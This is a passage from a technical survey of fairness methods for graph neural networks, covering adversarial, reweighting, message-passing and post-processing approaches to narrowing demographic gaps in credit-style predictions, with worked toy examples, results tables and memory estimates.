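| FairVGNN | at least K | 1 to K | mask, discriminator | nothing further |

All four methods pass messages over every node in full-batch training. The last column lists what would still need a large group of people if the GNN ran on parts of the graph. The adversary, the discriminator and NIFTY's similarity term each handle one person at a time, so they are easy to split across those parts. None of the methods needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of nodes.

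NIFTY's published algorithm encodes each person as recorded, with noise added, and with the sensitive attribute flipped, which takes three passes. A program that applies the noise and the flip to the same copy needs only two. This is consistent with Sasaki's measurements, in which NIFTY used at most 1.7 times the memory of a plain GCN. FairVGNN can process its K versions one after another and add up the gradients, which keeps memory use near that of one version but saves no time. FairGNN could avoid storing a second set of activations by freezing the estimator once it is trained and saving its guesses, which take 0.3 MB for large Pokec-z. This changes the method slightly, but it also stops the estimator from drifting towards vague guesses.

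### How training fails

Min-max training may never settle. For example, suppose one player picks x to minimise the product xy while the other picks y to maximise it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about half a per cent further away, and after 100 steps they are 64 per cent further from it. A classifier and an adversary can circle in a similar way, with the classifier removing group information from one direction of h while the adversary learns to detect it in another. Signs of this are that the adversary loss and ΔSP swing between epochs and that results depend on the random seed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, FairVGNN's gap on Credit with a GCN was 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 5.2, and FairGNN's on German with GraphSAGE was 7.7 with a standard deviation of 8.1. Adversaries aren't the only cause,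 because NIFTY varied almost as much on German (5.7 and 5.3).

An adversary can also be too weak to detect the sensitive information that remains. Suppose h is a single number, equal to 0 for everyone in region A and to either −1 or 1, equally often, in region B. A linear adversary can do no better than answer 50 per cent for everybody, so its loss is the same as if h contained no information about the region. Yet a cut-off of 0.5 approves half of region B and nobody in region A. FairGNN's covariance term would penalise this case because the average predictions differ, which is a good reason to keep both terms.

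The remedy is to freeze the trained model, train a new nonlinear classifier to predict the group from h, and test it on people whose groups are known. AUC is a better score for this test than accuracy, which can be high even when the classifier has learned nothing. On Credit, a classifier that puts everyone in the larger age group is right 91 per cent of the time.

The most misleading failure of these methods is a collapse to one predicted class, because it looks like success on the fairness measures. A model that gives everyone the same score incurs no fairness penalty, reveals nothing to an adversary and doesn't change its output when the sensitive attribute is flipped. All of these methods therefore reward a collapse, and only the prediction loss discourages it. On German with GIN, FairVGNN's accuracy of 70.2 per cent and F1 score of 82.4 are almost exactly those of a model that calls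 everyone a good risk. On Credit with a GCN it scored 78.0 and 87.1, against 77.9 and 87.6 for an all-positive prediction. Its four-point gain in accuracy over the untreated GCN may therefore come mostly from moving towards approving everyone. Its result on Credit with GraphSAGE is more convincing, because accuracy reached 79.9 per cent while ΔSP fell from 15.7 to 4.9. Reporting the share of positive predictions in each group exposes a collapse.

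Finding good weights takes many runs. Dai and Wang tested FairGNN's sensitivity to its two weights with five values of one and seven of the other. With five repeats each, that would be 175 training runs for one graph and one backbone. The weights also don't transfer well between backbones. They settled on α = 100 and β = 1 with a GCN but α = 2 and β = 0.1 with a GAT. Raising the covariance weight narrowed the gap steadily, whereas raising the adversary's weight narrowed it and then widened it. Someone with little time could therefore tune the covariance term first and add the adversary only if group information remains.

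### FairMIB: three views and no adversary

Several newer methods avoid the min-max game. FairMIB (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*) splits the graph into three views. The first has the features but no edges, and the second has the edges but identical features for everyone. For the third, the method multiplies each person's features by a weight, then spreads them over three hops in advance. The weight is one divided by the estimated probability, given the features, that the person belongs to their actual group. Someone with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 1.25, and someone with 0.1 gets 10, so people who are atypical of their group count for more.

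Three encoders turn the views into representations, and a compression term penalizes the information these representations carry. The decoder receives the combined representation along with the person's actual group. Because the decoder already has the group, encoding it again doesn't help, and the compression term tends to remove it from the representations. A third term makes the three representations of one person more similar and those of different people less similar.

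A practical drawback of this design is that the decoder and the weights in the third view both take the group as input, so a bank would need to know each new applicant's group. The loss also does not directly prevent the decoder from using the group to predict the label.

FairMIB runs three encoders, so it stores at least three sets of activations, but only the view without features needs message passing during training. The loss term that pushes different people's representations apart compares everyone in a batch with everyone else. If the batch were the whole of the large Pokec-z graph, the table of comparisons for one pair of views would take 18.4 GB, and there are three pairs. Liu and colleagues used an 8 GB graphics card, so they would have had to use smaller batches for these comparisons on a graph of that size. They don't report training times.

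| Graph | GCN | FairMIB |
|---|---|---|
| German | 71.0 / 33.8 | 70.2 / 0.4 |
| Credit | 74.0 / 12.5 | 78.6 / 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 82.6 / 6.9 | 85.6 / 1.2 |
| Pokec-z | 68.5 / 4.2 | 66.2 / 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 66.2 / 2.8 | 66.4 / 1.1 |

The gaps are small on every dataset, but the German and Credit results are again close to those of an all-positive prediction. FairMIB scored exactly 70.00 in accuracy and 82.35 in F1 on German, with no variation between runs, when any one of its three main components was removed. Those two scores together are possible only if the model classified everyone as a good risk. ΔSP would then be zero, but the paper reports 0.4 to 0.9 points. Recidivism and Pokec are better evidence, though on Recidivism DAB-GNN, another 2025 method, had higher accuracy (89.7) and a smaller gap (0.9) than FairMIB.

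Liu and colleagues also appear to have reused Wang and colleagues' 2022 results for two older methods, NIFTY and FairGNN. The accuracies and parity gaps on German, Credit and Recidivism match to the last digit, as do the standard deviations.

### Grad2Fair: training without demographic data

FairGNN can train when only a few people's demographic groups are known, but *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains without knowing any. It builds on the observation that, among the people a model misclassifies, the gradients of the loss can differ between demographic groups. The difference was clear on the German dataset, but on Pokec-z the two groups' gradients overlapped completely.

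The method first exaggerates the model's bias. After 50 or 100 ordinary epochs, it continues training only on the half of the training nodes about which the model is most confident, which should strengthen whatever shortcuts the model has learned. Next it takes the training nodes that this model misclassifies and measures how much each one's loss changes when that person's features change slightly. It rescales these sensitivities to values k between 0 and 1, then trains a new model in which each misclassified person has a weight of 1 + λk. With λ = 10, the most sensitive of them counts 11 times as much as someone the first model classified correctly.

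The method needs only one pass per training step, and the only extra data it keeps in memory between steps is one weight per person. Ranking people by confidence and rescaling k involve all training nodes, but use only one number for each. Zhu and colleagues measured seconds per epoch with a GCN on an RTX 3090. FairGKD and Fairwos also work without demographic data. FairGKD learns from models trained on only the features or only the edges, while Fairwos creates substitute groups and searches for similar people across them.

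| Graph | Plain GCN | Grad2Fair | FairGKD | Fairwos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Credit | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.440 |
| Pokec-z | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.453 |
| Pokec-n | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.426 |

An epoch on Pokec took less time than one on Recidivism, which suggests that the experiments used the small Pokec graphs. Computing requirements should grow as they do for a plain GNN, but the experiments don't show how well the method works on a large graph.

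ΔSP on Credit fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points with a GCN, though with a standard deviation of 4.6, and accuracy rose from 73.8 to 75.0 per cent. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy from 68.6 to 67.2 per cent. Both results omit the first stage because the method did better on these datasets without it. With GIN on Recidivism, the full method's F1 score fell considerably.

Choosing the settings is the harder problem. The search covered 13 lengths for the first stage, two for the second and 20 values of λ, or 520 combinations. Running all of them once on Pokec-z would take about three and a half hours, which is practical. But a bank with no demographic data can't tell which combination narrowed the gap, or whether to skip the first stage. Zhu and colleagues propose a substitute measure, the distance between the two highest peaks in the distribution of gradients. On three families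 of artificial graphs, it correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias they had built in. Where the groups' gradients overlap, as on Pokec-z, the peaks needn't correspond to the groups. A bank would still need a small sample of clients who have agreed to state their group, if only to check the result.

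## Reweighting nodes and building fairness into message passing

Grad2Fair has to estimate which people to weight more heavily in training. A bank that knows its training clients' groups can set these weights directly. It can also correct people's features or representations as they spread through the graph, which addresses bias from the edges as well as the labels.

### Weighting people by the size of their group

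The simplest rule gives each person the weight N / N_ys, where N is the number of training examples and N_ys is the number that share the person's label and group. In the toy bank, three A clients would repay, so each gets a weight of 8/3, or 2.67. B2, the only B client who would repay, gets 8. Each combination of region and label then has the same total weight, as it would under strict undersampling, but the bank keeps all eight clients. Oversampling gets the same balance by copying people from the smaller combinations, along with their edges.

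Li and colleagues tested both rules with GraphSAGE on German, Recidivism and Credit. On all three graphs, each rule gave a smaller ΔSP than EDITS, NIFTY, FairGNN and the newer counterfactual method CAF. Reweighting stores one extra number per training example and adds no settings to tune, so it belongs in any comparison of more elaborate methods.

Reweighting can let a few people dominate training. If only five of 100 labelled people belong to a combination, each gets a weight of 20, and the model may memorise them instead of learning a general pattern.

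### FairGB: mixing pairs of people

FairGB, the method that Li and colleagues propose, creates new examples to reduce this risk. After a few ordinary epochs, it makes one artificial person per training example in every epoch, by mixing the original with a randomly chosen partner. The partner has either the same label and a different group, or a different label and the same group. The features and labels are weighted averages:

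x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and y_mix = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.75, A1 (savings score 8, would repay) and B2 (score 7, would repay) produce a client with a score of 7.75 who would repay. A1 and A2 (score 3, would not repay) produce one with a score of 6.75 and a label of 0.75.

FairGB mixes neighbourhoods in the same proportions. A1's neighbours are A2 and A4, and B2's are B1 and B3. Each time FairGB draws a neighbour for the artificial client made from A1 and B2, A2 and A4 each have a probability of 0.375, and B1 and B3 each have a probability of 0.125. The number of neighbours follows the pattern in the original graph. Artificial clients can therefore have ties to both regions, unlike most clients in the toy bank.

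Li and colleagues prove that either kind of partner can make group and label independent. If λ averages one half, choosing partners from the other group makes each region account for half of the people who would repay and half of those who wouldn't, while choosing partners with the other label means that half of the people in each region would repay.

However, FairGB uses both kinds of partner, and the combination doesn't balance the data exactly. Suppose three of four clients in group A and one of two in group B would repay. An equal mix of the two kinds changes the expected repayment share from 75 to 57 per cent in group A and from 50 to 60 per cent in group B. In the original tests, an equal mix gave about the best results, and mixes with between 30 and 80 per cent of one kind worked nearly as well.

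The second part of FairGB adjusts the weights so that each combination of group and label contributes equally to training. For each person in a mixed pair, it measures the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output, which is larger when the prediction is further from that person's label. It adds up these gradients for each combination, then sets the weight to the total for all combinations divided by that combination's sum. If the sums are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the weights are 1.67, 5, 10 and 10. A combination with a small sum gets a larger weight, whether the sum is small because the combination has few members or because the model already predicts them well.

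The table gives accuracy in per cent, then ΔSP in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | German | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GraphSAGE | 71.8 / 28.2 | 88.6 / 3.8 | 75.8 / 15.9 |
| Reweighting by count | 70.4 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 0.7 | 75.2 / 4.6 |
| Oversampling | 70.0 / 4.0 | 89.4 / 1.7 | 79.1 / 3.9 |
| FairGB, mixing only | 71.8 / 7.1 | 94.0 / 1.4 | 74.5 / 6.8 |
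| FairGB, gradient weights only | 70.4 / 4.1 | 87.2 / 1.3 | 78.2 / 5.8 |
| FairGB | 70.8 / 2.2 | 92.6 / 0.8 | 79.4 / 1.6 |

The best evidence for FairGB comes from Recidivism, where accuracy rose by four points and the gap shrank. Only 100 people had labels for training, so the artificial examples probably helped with accuracy, but simple reweighting narrowed the gap just as much. The results on German are again close to those of a model that classifies everyone as a good risk. On Credit, Li and colleagues report a gap of 1.6 points in their main comparison but 3.3 in their test of the components, and they don't explain the difference. None of the three graphs contains real social ties, so these results don't show how well the mixing would work on a social network.

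FairGB leaves information about the group in the model's representations. In a plot of these representations for Recidivism, the two racial groups were easy to tell apart, but the boundary between them was roughly perpendicular to the one between the labels. A classifier trained to guess the group from the representations would probably succeed, even though the decisions differ little between groups. That test is useful for checking an adversarial method but would be misleading here.

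### Why FairGB can need so much memory

Li and colleagues report no memory measurements, but two features of their method could explain high memory use. The first is that every epoch adds one artificial person, with a set of edges, per training example. If 60 per cent of all nodes are training examples, the GNN processes 60 per cent more nodes. On large Pokec-z, where only about a tenth of users have known labels, the increase would be about 6 per cent.

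The mixed neighbourhoods could take far more space. The equations define each one as a probability for every node in the graph, and many of these probabilities are zero. Storing them all would require a table with one row per training example and one column per node. With 60 per cent of the labelled people used for training, the table would take about 1.1 GB on large Pokec-z and 230 GB on Wikidata.

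A sparse version would store only the neighbours of the two people in each pair. On large Pokec-z that is about 50 entries per artificial person, or a few megabytes in total. Anyone running FairGB on a large graph should first check how the code stores these probabilities. The trained model is an ordinary GNN, so scoring new applicants needs neither the artificial people nor the applicants' groups.

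### FairSIN: adding features from the other group

Yang and colleagues designed FairSIN to avoid the information loss caused by deleting edges or masking features. It adds features from neighbours in the other group to offset what a person's own features reveal about group membership.

The simplest variant, FairSIN-G, multiplies the weight of every cross-group edge by 1 + δ. This has a limited effect when such edges are rare. If they make up 5 per cent of a graph's edges, δ = 1 raises their share of the total weight to only 9.5 per cent.

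FairSIN-F changes the features instead. Users in the large Pokec graphs have on average fewer than one neighbour from the other region, so many have nobody whose features they could use. The method therefore trains a small neural network on the people who do have such neighbours. From a person's own features, the network predicts the average features of that person's neighbours in the other group. Everyone's new features are

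x̃ = x + δ × prediction(x)

The bank can calculate these for a new applicant without knowing the applicant's group. With FairSIN-G, it would need to know the group to set the edge weights.

Yang and colleagues show that the correction multiplies by 1 − δ the average margin by which a fixed linear function favours a person's true group. The margin is therefore zero at δ = 1 and reverses when δ is larger. But a smaller margin for the fixed function doesn't always make the group harder for a newly trained classifier to guess.

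In the toy bank, for example, only A4 and B4 have a neighbour in the other region, and their scores are 6 and 4. The straight line through these two examples predicts 10 − x. With δ = 0.5, every score becomes 5 + 0.5x. This halves the difference between the regional averages, but it also halves every other difference between scores, so a classifier trained on the new scores could predict the region as well as before.

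The method works better when there are several features. The prediction reinforces a useful feature that is similar among neighbours from different groups, while a feature that differs between groups partly cancels out, so the group accounts for less of the variation in the data. In tests by Yang and colleagues, newly trained predictors were less able to identify the group from the corrected features.

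The full version of FairSIN applies such a correction before every layer and trains the small networks together with the GNN. It also adds a discriminator, as FairVGNN does. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP for a GCN, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Recidivism | Large Pokec-n | Large Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GCN | 87.6 / 6.9 | 68.6 / 3.8 | 66.8 / 4.0 |
| FairSIN-G | 85.6 / 6.6 | 68.2 / 2.6 | 65.7 / 3.5 |
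| FairSIN-F | 87.6 / 5.5 | 68.0 / 1.2 | 66.4 / 2.5 |
| Corrections in every layer, no discriminator | 87.4 / 5.7 | 68.7 / 2.2 | 66.4 / 2.7 |
| Discriminator only | 87.3 / 5.9 | 68.4 / 2.5 | 65.9 / 2.0 |
| Full FairSIN | 87.7 / 4.6 | 69.3 / 0.6 | 67.8 / 1.5 |

The full version was the fairest and most accurate on all three graphs. Yang and colleagues consider the added features the most important part, but on Pokec-z the discriminator alone left a smaller gap than the added features alone. Many of the gaps had a standard deviation of about one point, so the ranking of the partial versions is uncertain. FairSIN-F achieved much of the improvement without changing the GNN, which makes it a good first choice for a team that can edit data but not training code. FairSIN-G was less reliable, and with GraphSAGE on Recidivism it widened the gap from 1.1 to 4.0 points.

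FairSIN's computation grows linearly with graph size because it compares people only along existing edges. Its small networks have three layers each, so correcting two GNN layers can add as many as six sets of activations. The full version still trained faster than EDITS, NIFTY, FairGNN and FairVGNN on Recidivism and Credit.

*FnRGNN* (Park and Lim, 2025) reduces the weight of cross-group edges, the opposite of what FairSIN-G does. This should make the groups easier to tell apart, by the averaging argument in the first section. The method predicts a number instead of a class. It also adds penalties that align the two groups' representations and predictions. The penalties may compensate for the effect of the edge weights, so a small overall gap doesn't show that reducing those weights helped.

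### FMP: correcting the gap between rounds

FairSIN changes what goes into each round of message passing. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, change the rounds themselves. Their method, FMP, which they first released in 2022, builds on a way of separating prediction from message passing that another GNN, APPNP, also uses. A small neural network first turns each person's features into scores, and the scores then spread along the edges:

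H ← (1 − γ)SH + γH⁰

H⁰ contains the initial scores, and S combines each person's scores with their neighbours' scores. With γ = 0.1, the result of each round is 90 per cent this combination and 10 per cent the initial scores. Each round is also one step of gradient descent on an objective that favours scores close to both the neighbours' scores and the initial ones.

FMP adds a third term to that objective, λ_f times the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, summed over all classes. For each class, it keeps a correction that accumulates this difference from round to round, capped at λ_f in either direction. After combining the neighbours' scores, it uses the correction to bring the two groups' predictions closer together. The correction is part of the model, so the training loss has no fairness term.

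Kariotakis and Konar point out that the added penalty depends on probabilities, which makes the objective non-convex, so the rounds may not converge to the best solution. They also note that the balance between accuracy and fairness is very sensitive to the settings. Their method, FairProp, replaces the penalty with a much simpler operation.

### FairProp: two sources of the gap

FairProp, released in October 2026, starts from an upper bound on the smooth gap that fairness penalties use. For two classes and the usual softmax output, the bound is

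gap ≤ 0.354 × ( ‖W‖δ + 2s )

Here δ is the largest distance between any two groups' mean representations just before the output. W contains the weights of the last layer, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The spread s is the square root of the largest total variance within any group after applying W. The factor 0.354 is ½/√2, where ½ is an upper bound on how fast softmax can change.

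The proof compares each group's average prediction with the prediction for that group's average representation. The distance between the groups' average representations limits how much the predictions for those averages can differ, and the spread within each group limits the error from replacing the group by its average. Unlike the new bound, an earlier bound for a method called FairGAT multiplied a measure of spread by the square root of the number of nodes, so it became less informative as the graph grew.

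The bound is still loose in practice. With ‖W‖ = 1, δ = 0.5 and s = 1, the gap could be as large as 0.88. Setting δ to zero lowers the limit only to 0.71. The spread can't be zero, because a useful model has to give different scores to people in the same group. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what to control than for predicting the gap in a trained model.

### Shifting the group means

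FairProp adds one operation to APPNP. After each round, it shifts everyone's representation by the overall mean minus the mean of that person's group:

h′ᵥ = hᵥ + h̄ − h̄ₖ

where h̄ is the mean over all people and h̄ₖ is the mean over group k. Every group then has the same mean, so δ = 0. Among all changes that make the means equal, this is the smallest, measured by the sum of squares. For this reason, Kariotakis and Konar call it a projection.

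Suppose four clients are connected in a line, in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. The table starts with their scores after ordinary message passing converges. The last two columns show their scores after shifting once at the end and after shifting every round, calculated with the paper's formulas for γ = 0.1.

| Client | No shift | One shift at the end | A shift after every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 6 | 5.61 |
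| A2 | 4 | 2 | 2.39 |
| B1 | 3 | 5 | 4.61 |
| B2 | 1 | 3 | 3.39 |

Before the shift, the mean is 6 for region A, 2 for region B and 4 overall. A single shift subtracts 2 from each A client and adds 2 to each B client, so both regional means become 4.

As with a penalty on the smooth gap, equal means don't guarantee equal decisions. In both of the last two columns, if the bank approves scores above 4, it accepts A1 and B1, and ΔSP is zero. If it approves scores above 5, it accepts only A1, and ΔSP is 0.5, because the scores in region A are more spread out. Two groups with the same mean but different spreads can also be easy to tell apart, so a classifier could still use group membership. When the output is a linear function, as in regression, the spread term disappears and equal means do guarantee equal average predictions.

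The shift adds little time or memory to a round, because its time grows with n × d and its memory with K × d. The backward pass applies the same shift to the gradients, so the program doesn't need to store activations for it. In classification, FairProp spreads only one score per class, so with two classes and two groups the means are four numbers. Kariotakis and Konar ran the large Pokec graphs on an 8 GB graphics card.

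### Shifting in every round or once at the end

The bound concerns only the final representation, so a single shift after the last round would also make δ zero. Kariotakis and Konar argue that shifting in every round is better because it looks for the scores that best fit the graph and the initial predictions among all scores with equal group means. Shifting only at the end means finding the best scores without that restriction and then moving them.

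In the example, a single shift moves everyone by 2 points. With repeated shifts, A1 and B2 move by 2.39 points, but A2 and B1 move by only 1.61. The correction passes along the edges between rounds, and A2 and B1 are next to someone whose correction goes in the opposite direction. Written out for a single score, the final result is

x = y − Q⁻¹a × g / (aᵀQ⁻¹a), where Q = I − (1 − γ)S

The vector y contains the unshifted scores, and g is the difference between the groups' means. The vector a has 1/n_A for each member of group A and −1/n_B for each member of group B. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ spreads the correction over the graph. With a single shift at the end, Q⁻¹ drops out of the formula and everyone in a group moves by the same amount.

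With two classes, a single shift applied to a trained model is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off, so it can't change the order of people within a group. Repeated shifts can change that order, and the rest of the model learns its weights with the shifts in place.

Kariotakis and Konar also object that a single shift moves the smaller group further. On Credit, members of the smaller age group would move by 91 per cent of the difference in means and everyone else by 9 per cent. They argue that the smaller group bears most of the loss in accuracy as a result. But if that group starts with lower scores, the larger shift also brings more of its members above the cut-off. The shift within each FairProp round has the same imbalance, although message passing then redistributes its effect.

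The paper illustrates the advantage on an artificial graph with 40 people in one group and 240 in the other. Repeated shifts equalised the means and reduced the spread within groups, while a single shift left the spread unchanged. This supports the theory, but showing how much the repeated shifts help would require comparing accuracy and ΔSP on real graphs.

The rounds converge to a unique solution. With γ = 0.1, each round removes at least 10 per cent of the remaining distance to it, so up to 35 per cent of the initial distance (0.9¹⁰) could remain after the ten rounds used in the experiments. The group means are still equal, because every round ends with a shift that equalises them.

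### FairProp's results

The table compares FairProp with its APPNP backbone and two other methods that modify message passing. FairGAT adjusts the attention weights on edges. Each entry gives accuracy and ΔSP, averaged over 20 runs.

| Graph | APPNP | FairProp | FMP | FairGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 / 3.5 | 80.8 / 0.4 | 81.2 / 3.5 | 79.4 / 1.2 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 / 18.4 | 66.8 / 3.5 | 69.8 / 19.1 | 67.8 / 15.1 |
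| Large Pokec-z | 67.6 / 5.2 | 67.2 / 0.7 | 65.8 / 3.9 | 69.4 / 2.0 |
| Large Pokec-n | 67.7 / 6.6 | 67.3 / 0.2 | 65.3 / 1.7 | 68.6 / 2.3 |

FairProp cut the gap by at least four fifths on every graph and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On Credit, the model probably didn't collapse to one class, because its accuracy is about three points higher than predicting all positives would give. On Recidivism, equal means weren't enough to close the gap, which remained at 3.5 points.

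These figures aren't comparable with most other results on the same datasets. Kariotakis and Konar used gender instead of region as the sensitive attribute on Pokec, and their Recidivism graph has 6,172 people instead of the usual 18,876. They ran the other methods with the settings from the original papers where available, and those settings may not suit the changed data. For FairProp and APPNP, they used γ = 0.3 on Recidivism and 0.1 elsewhere. They didn't report ΔEO, so the tests don't show whether qualified people in each group were equally likely to get a positive prediction.

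FairProp has two optional settings. The first allows a small difference between group means instead of removing it completely. Tolerances below about 0.01 changed little. Larger ones widened the gap but hardly affected classification accuracy, so there was little reason to use them on these graphs. But in the regression test on German, a tolerance reduced the average error from 0.481 to 0.448, compared with 0.404 for APPNP.

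The second setting penalises the spread within groups, which is the other source of the gap in the bound. In link prediction, a strong penalty brought the gap to zero, but the AUC collapsed because all representations had moved towards a single point. The results in the table don't use this penalty.

### Changing the Laplacian

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, reduce the difference between group means gradually instead of removing it in one step. Their method modifies the Laplacian, the matrix that measures how much each person differs from their neighbours. Without learned weights, one round of diffusion on the graph is

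x ← x − Δx

where Δ is the normalised Laplacian. The simplest of their three versions replaces Δ with

Δ + γzzᵀ

The vector z has the same positive value for everyone in one group and the same negative value for everyone in the other, and it is scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The product zᵀx is then proportional to the difference between the group means, and the new term pushes that difference towards zero.

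Written out, zzᵀ is a dense matrix, which would take 18.4 GB on large Pokec-z. The program never needs to build it, because

(zzᵀ)x = z(zᵀx)

It first calculates the single number zᵀx, then multiplies z by it. Storing z takes only 0.3 MB on that graph, and the extra time per layer grows linearly with the number of people.

In the four-client example, z is (½, ½, −½, −½) and x is (8, 4, 3, 1), so zᵀx is 4. With γ = 0.5, the extra term subtracts 1 from each A client and adds 1 to each B client, which halves the difference between the means. With γ = 1, it moves each client by 2, the same as one FairProp shift. Higher values aren't necessarily fairer, because in this simplified step a γ above 2 would reverse the groups and leave a larger difference than before.

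The other two versions target patterns in the data that fade slowly. Each round of diffusion multiplies each eigenvector of the Laplacian by 1 minus its eigenvalue, so a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.1 keeps 35 per cent of its strength after ten rounds. If that pattern closely matches group membership, the difference between groups also persists. Raising the eigenvalue to 0.6 would leave 0.01 per cent.

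Fair Spectral Projection raises these eigenvalues by adding a term like zzᵀ for each slow pattern that correlates with the group. The program must first find the eigenvectors, but it needs only a few and can compute them by repeated sparse multiplication. Fair Spectral Filter raises the eigenvalues with a polynomial of the Laplacian. A polynomial of degree K takes K sparse multiplications per layer, and the program never stores the increasingly dense powers of the matrix.

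Pérez-Peralta and colleagues prove that all three versions eventually bring the difference between group means to zero under diffusion. A real network has only a few layers, and its output passes through learned weights and a cut-off, so the proof doesn't guarantee a ΔSP of zero. In their tests, the average ΔSP across datasets fell for eight of the nine combinations of fairness method and network type. In the ninth, the simplest version raised it from 10.4 to 17.1 points. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly nine points even for one of the most successful combinations.

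The extra terms add little overhead, but the network to which the paper adds them is computationally demanding. Neural Sheaf Diffusion learns a small matrix for each end of every edge, usually from the features of the two people the edge connects. It therefore can't use the sparse format that saves memory with a GCN. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues note that the same changes apply to simpler networks such as GCN, which would be more practical for a large graph.

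Like FMP and FairProp, the simplest version needs every new applicant's group. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues suggest using a classifier's probabilities when the group is unknown, but leave that to future work.

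## Adjusting predictions after training

Post-processing changes only the decisions a bank makes from a trained model's scores, so it takes little computation and works with any GNN. However, two applicants with the same score may get different decisions.

### A separate cut-off for each group

Suppose a trained GNN scores 2,000 clients, half of them in a protected group. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves 300 of the protected clients and 400 of the others, so ΔSP is 10 percentage points. If another 100 protected clients score between 0.45 and 0.5, lowering their group's cut-off to 0.45 gives both groups an approval rate of 40 per cent. The bank could instead raise the cut-off for everyone else until only 300 of them qualify, or move both cut-offs until each group has 350 approvals. ΔSP is zero in every case, but the total amount of lending and the number of people who lose a loan differ.

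A program can find these cut-offs without labels by sorting each group's scores and taking the score at the desired rank. Closing ΔEO does require labels, because the cut-offs must approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show that one fixed cut-off per group is enough for this if the scores vary continuously.

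Cut-offs chosen to reduce ΔEO are imprecise when groups are small. If a group's true positive rate is 70 per cent, an estimate from about 104 people, as in the large Pokec-n test set, has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Cut-offs that close the gap exactly on a validation set of that size can leave a gap of several points among new people.

*Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification* (Kamiran, Karim and Zhang, 2012) proposes reject-option classification, which changes decisions only where the model is least certain. The bank chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1. Among clients with scores between 1 − θ and θ, it approves everyone in the protected group and rejects everyone else. With θ = 0.6, a client in the protected group who scores 0.45 gets a loan, while a client outside it who scores 0.55 does not.

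This amounts to a cut-off of 0.4 for the protected group and 0.6 for the others. The bank only has to tune one number, but the cut-offs must lie equally far from 0.5, so it can't always choose the pair that loses the least accuracy. The rule also treats scores as probabilities. If a GNN is overconfident and gives nearly everyone a score close to 0 or 1, a narrow band will contain almost nobody.

### When the rule has to toss a coin

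Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same false positive rate as well as the same true positive rate. Moving a cut-off changes both rates, and there may be no useful pair of rates that both groups can reach. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs within a group. The table gives an invented example.

| Rule | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would not |
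|---|---|---|
| Region B, cut-off 0.5 | 70% | 20% |
| Region A, cut-off 0.8 | 50% | 0% |
| Region A, cut-off 0.3 | 90% | 40% |
| Region A, coin toss between 0.8 and 0.3 | 70% | 20% |

Clients in region A who score above 0.8 always get a loan, and those below 0.3 never do. A coin toss decides for everyone in between.

The coin toss can make decisions in region A worse without improving any in region B. A single cut-off of 0.55 in region A might approve 85 per cent of the good borrowers and 20 per cent of the bad ones, but equalized odds rules it out because the model can't do as well in region B. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive, since the bank can regain the lost accuracy only by improving its predictions for the group the model serves worst.

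Allowing a small difference between groups' error rates can remove the need for randomness. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example in which fixed cut-offs are optimal once the error rates may differ by up to five percentage points. They use a linear program to find the best rule for any chosen tolerance and have released the code.

The method of Hardt and colleagues also works when a vendor supplies only yes-or-no decisions. The bank then sets four probabilities of a final yes, one for each combination of group and original decision. A linear program again finds the best values.

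### PostProcess: turning some refusals into approvals

PostProcess, the second method that Merchant and Castillo proposed in 2023, varies only one of those four probabilities. It randomly selects a fraction γ of the people in the protected group who have negative predictions, makes their predictions positive and gives them a very high score. All other predictions stay the same, so nobody loses a positive decision.

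In the example above, 700 protected clients have negative predictions. The table shows the effect of different values of γ.

| γ | Predictions changed | Protected group's approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 10 points against the protected group |
| 0.1 | 70 | 37% | 3 points against it |
| 0.143 | 100 | 40% | none |
| 0.2 | 140 | 44% | 4 points in its favour |
| 0.3 | 210 | 51% | 11 points in its favour |
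| 0.4 | 280 | 58% | 18 points in its favour |

If p₁ is the protected group's approval rate and p₀ is everyone else's, the gap closes at

γ = (p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

The bank can calculate this value from the predictions instead of searching for it. If γ is more than twice this value, the gap is wider than it was at the start. If the protected group already has the higher approval rate, any positive γ widens the gap.

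Merchant and Castillo tried values of γ from 0.1 to 0.4. On Credit, ΔSP fell as γ grew, then rose because the method overcorrected in favour of the protected group. AUC fell throughout, while ΔEO rose. The method's random changes to predictions always raise the protected group's true positive rate, so the steady rise in ΔEO suggests that this rate was already higher than the other group's.

They also report that one percentage point of γ corresponded to seven people on Credit. That implies about 700 negative predictions in the protected group, but a fifth of the dataset contains only about 540 people from the smaller age group. The code may therefore have treated the larger age group as protected. Anyone running PostProcess should check which group is labelled 1.

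Merchant and Castillo report that a light version of PostProcess lowered ΔSP on the German dataset by up to 80 per cent, while accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. But they define the light version as the setting where ΔSP is halfway between its original value and the lowest they could reach, so it can't lower ΔSP by more than half. The 80 per cent figure may belong to the full version.

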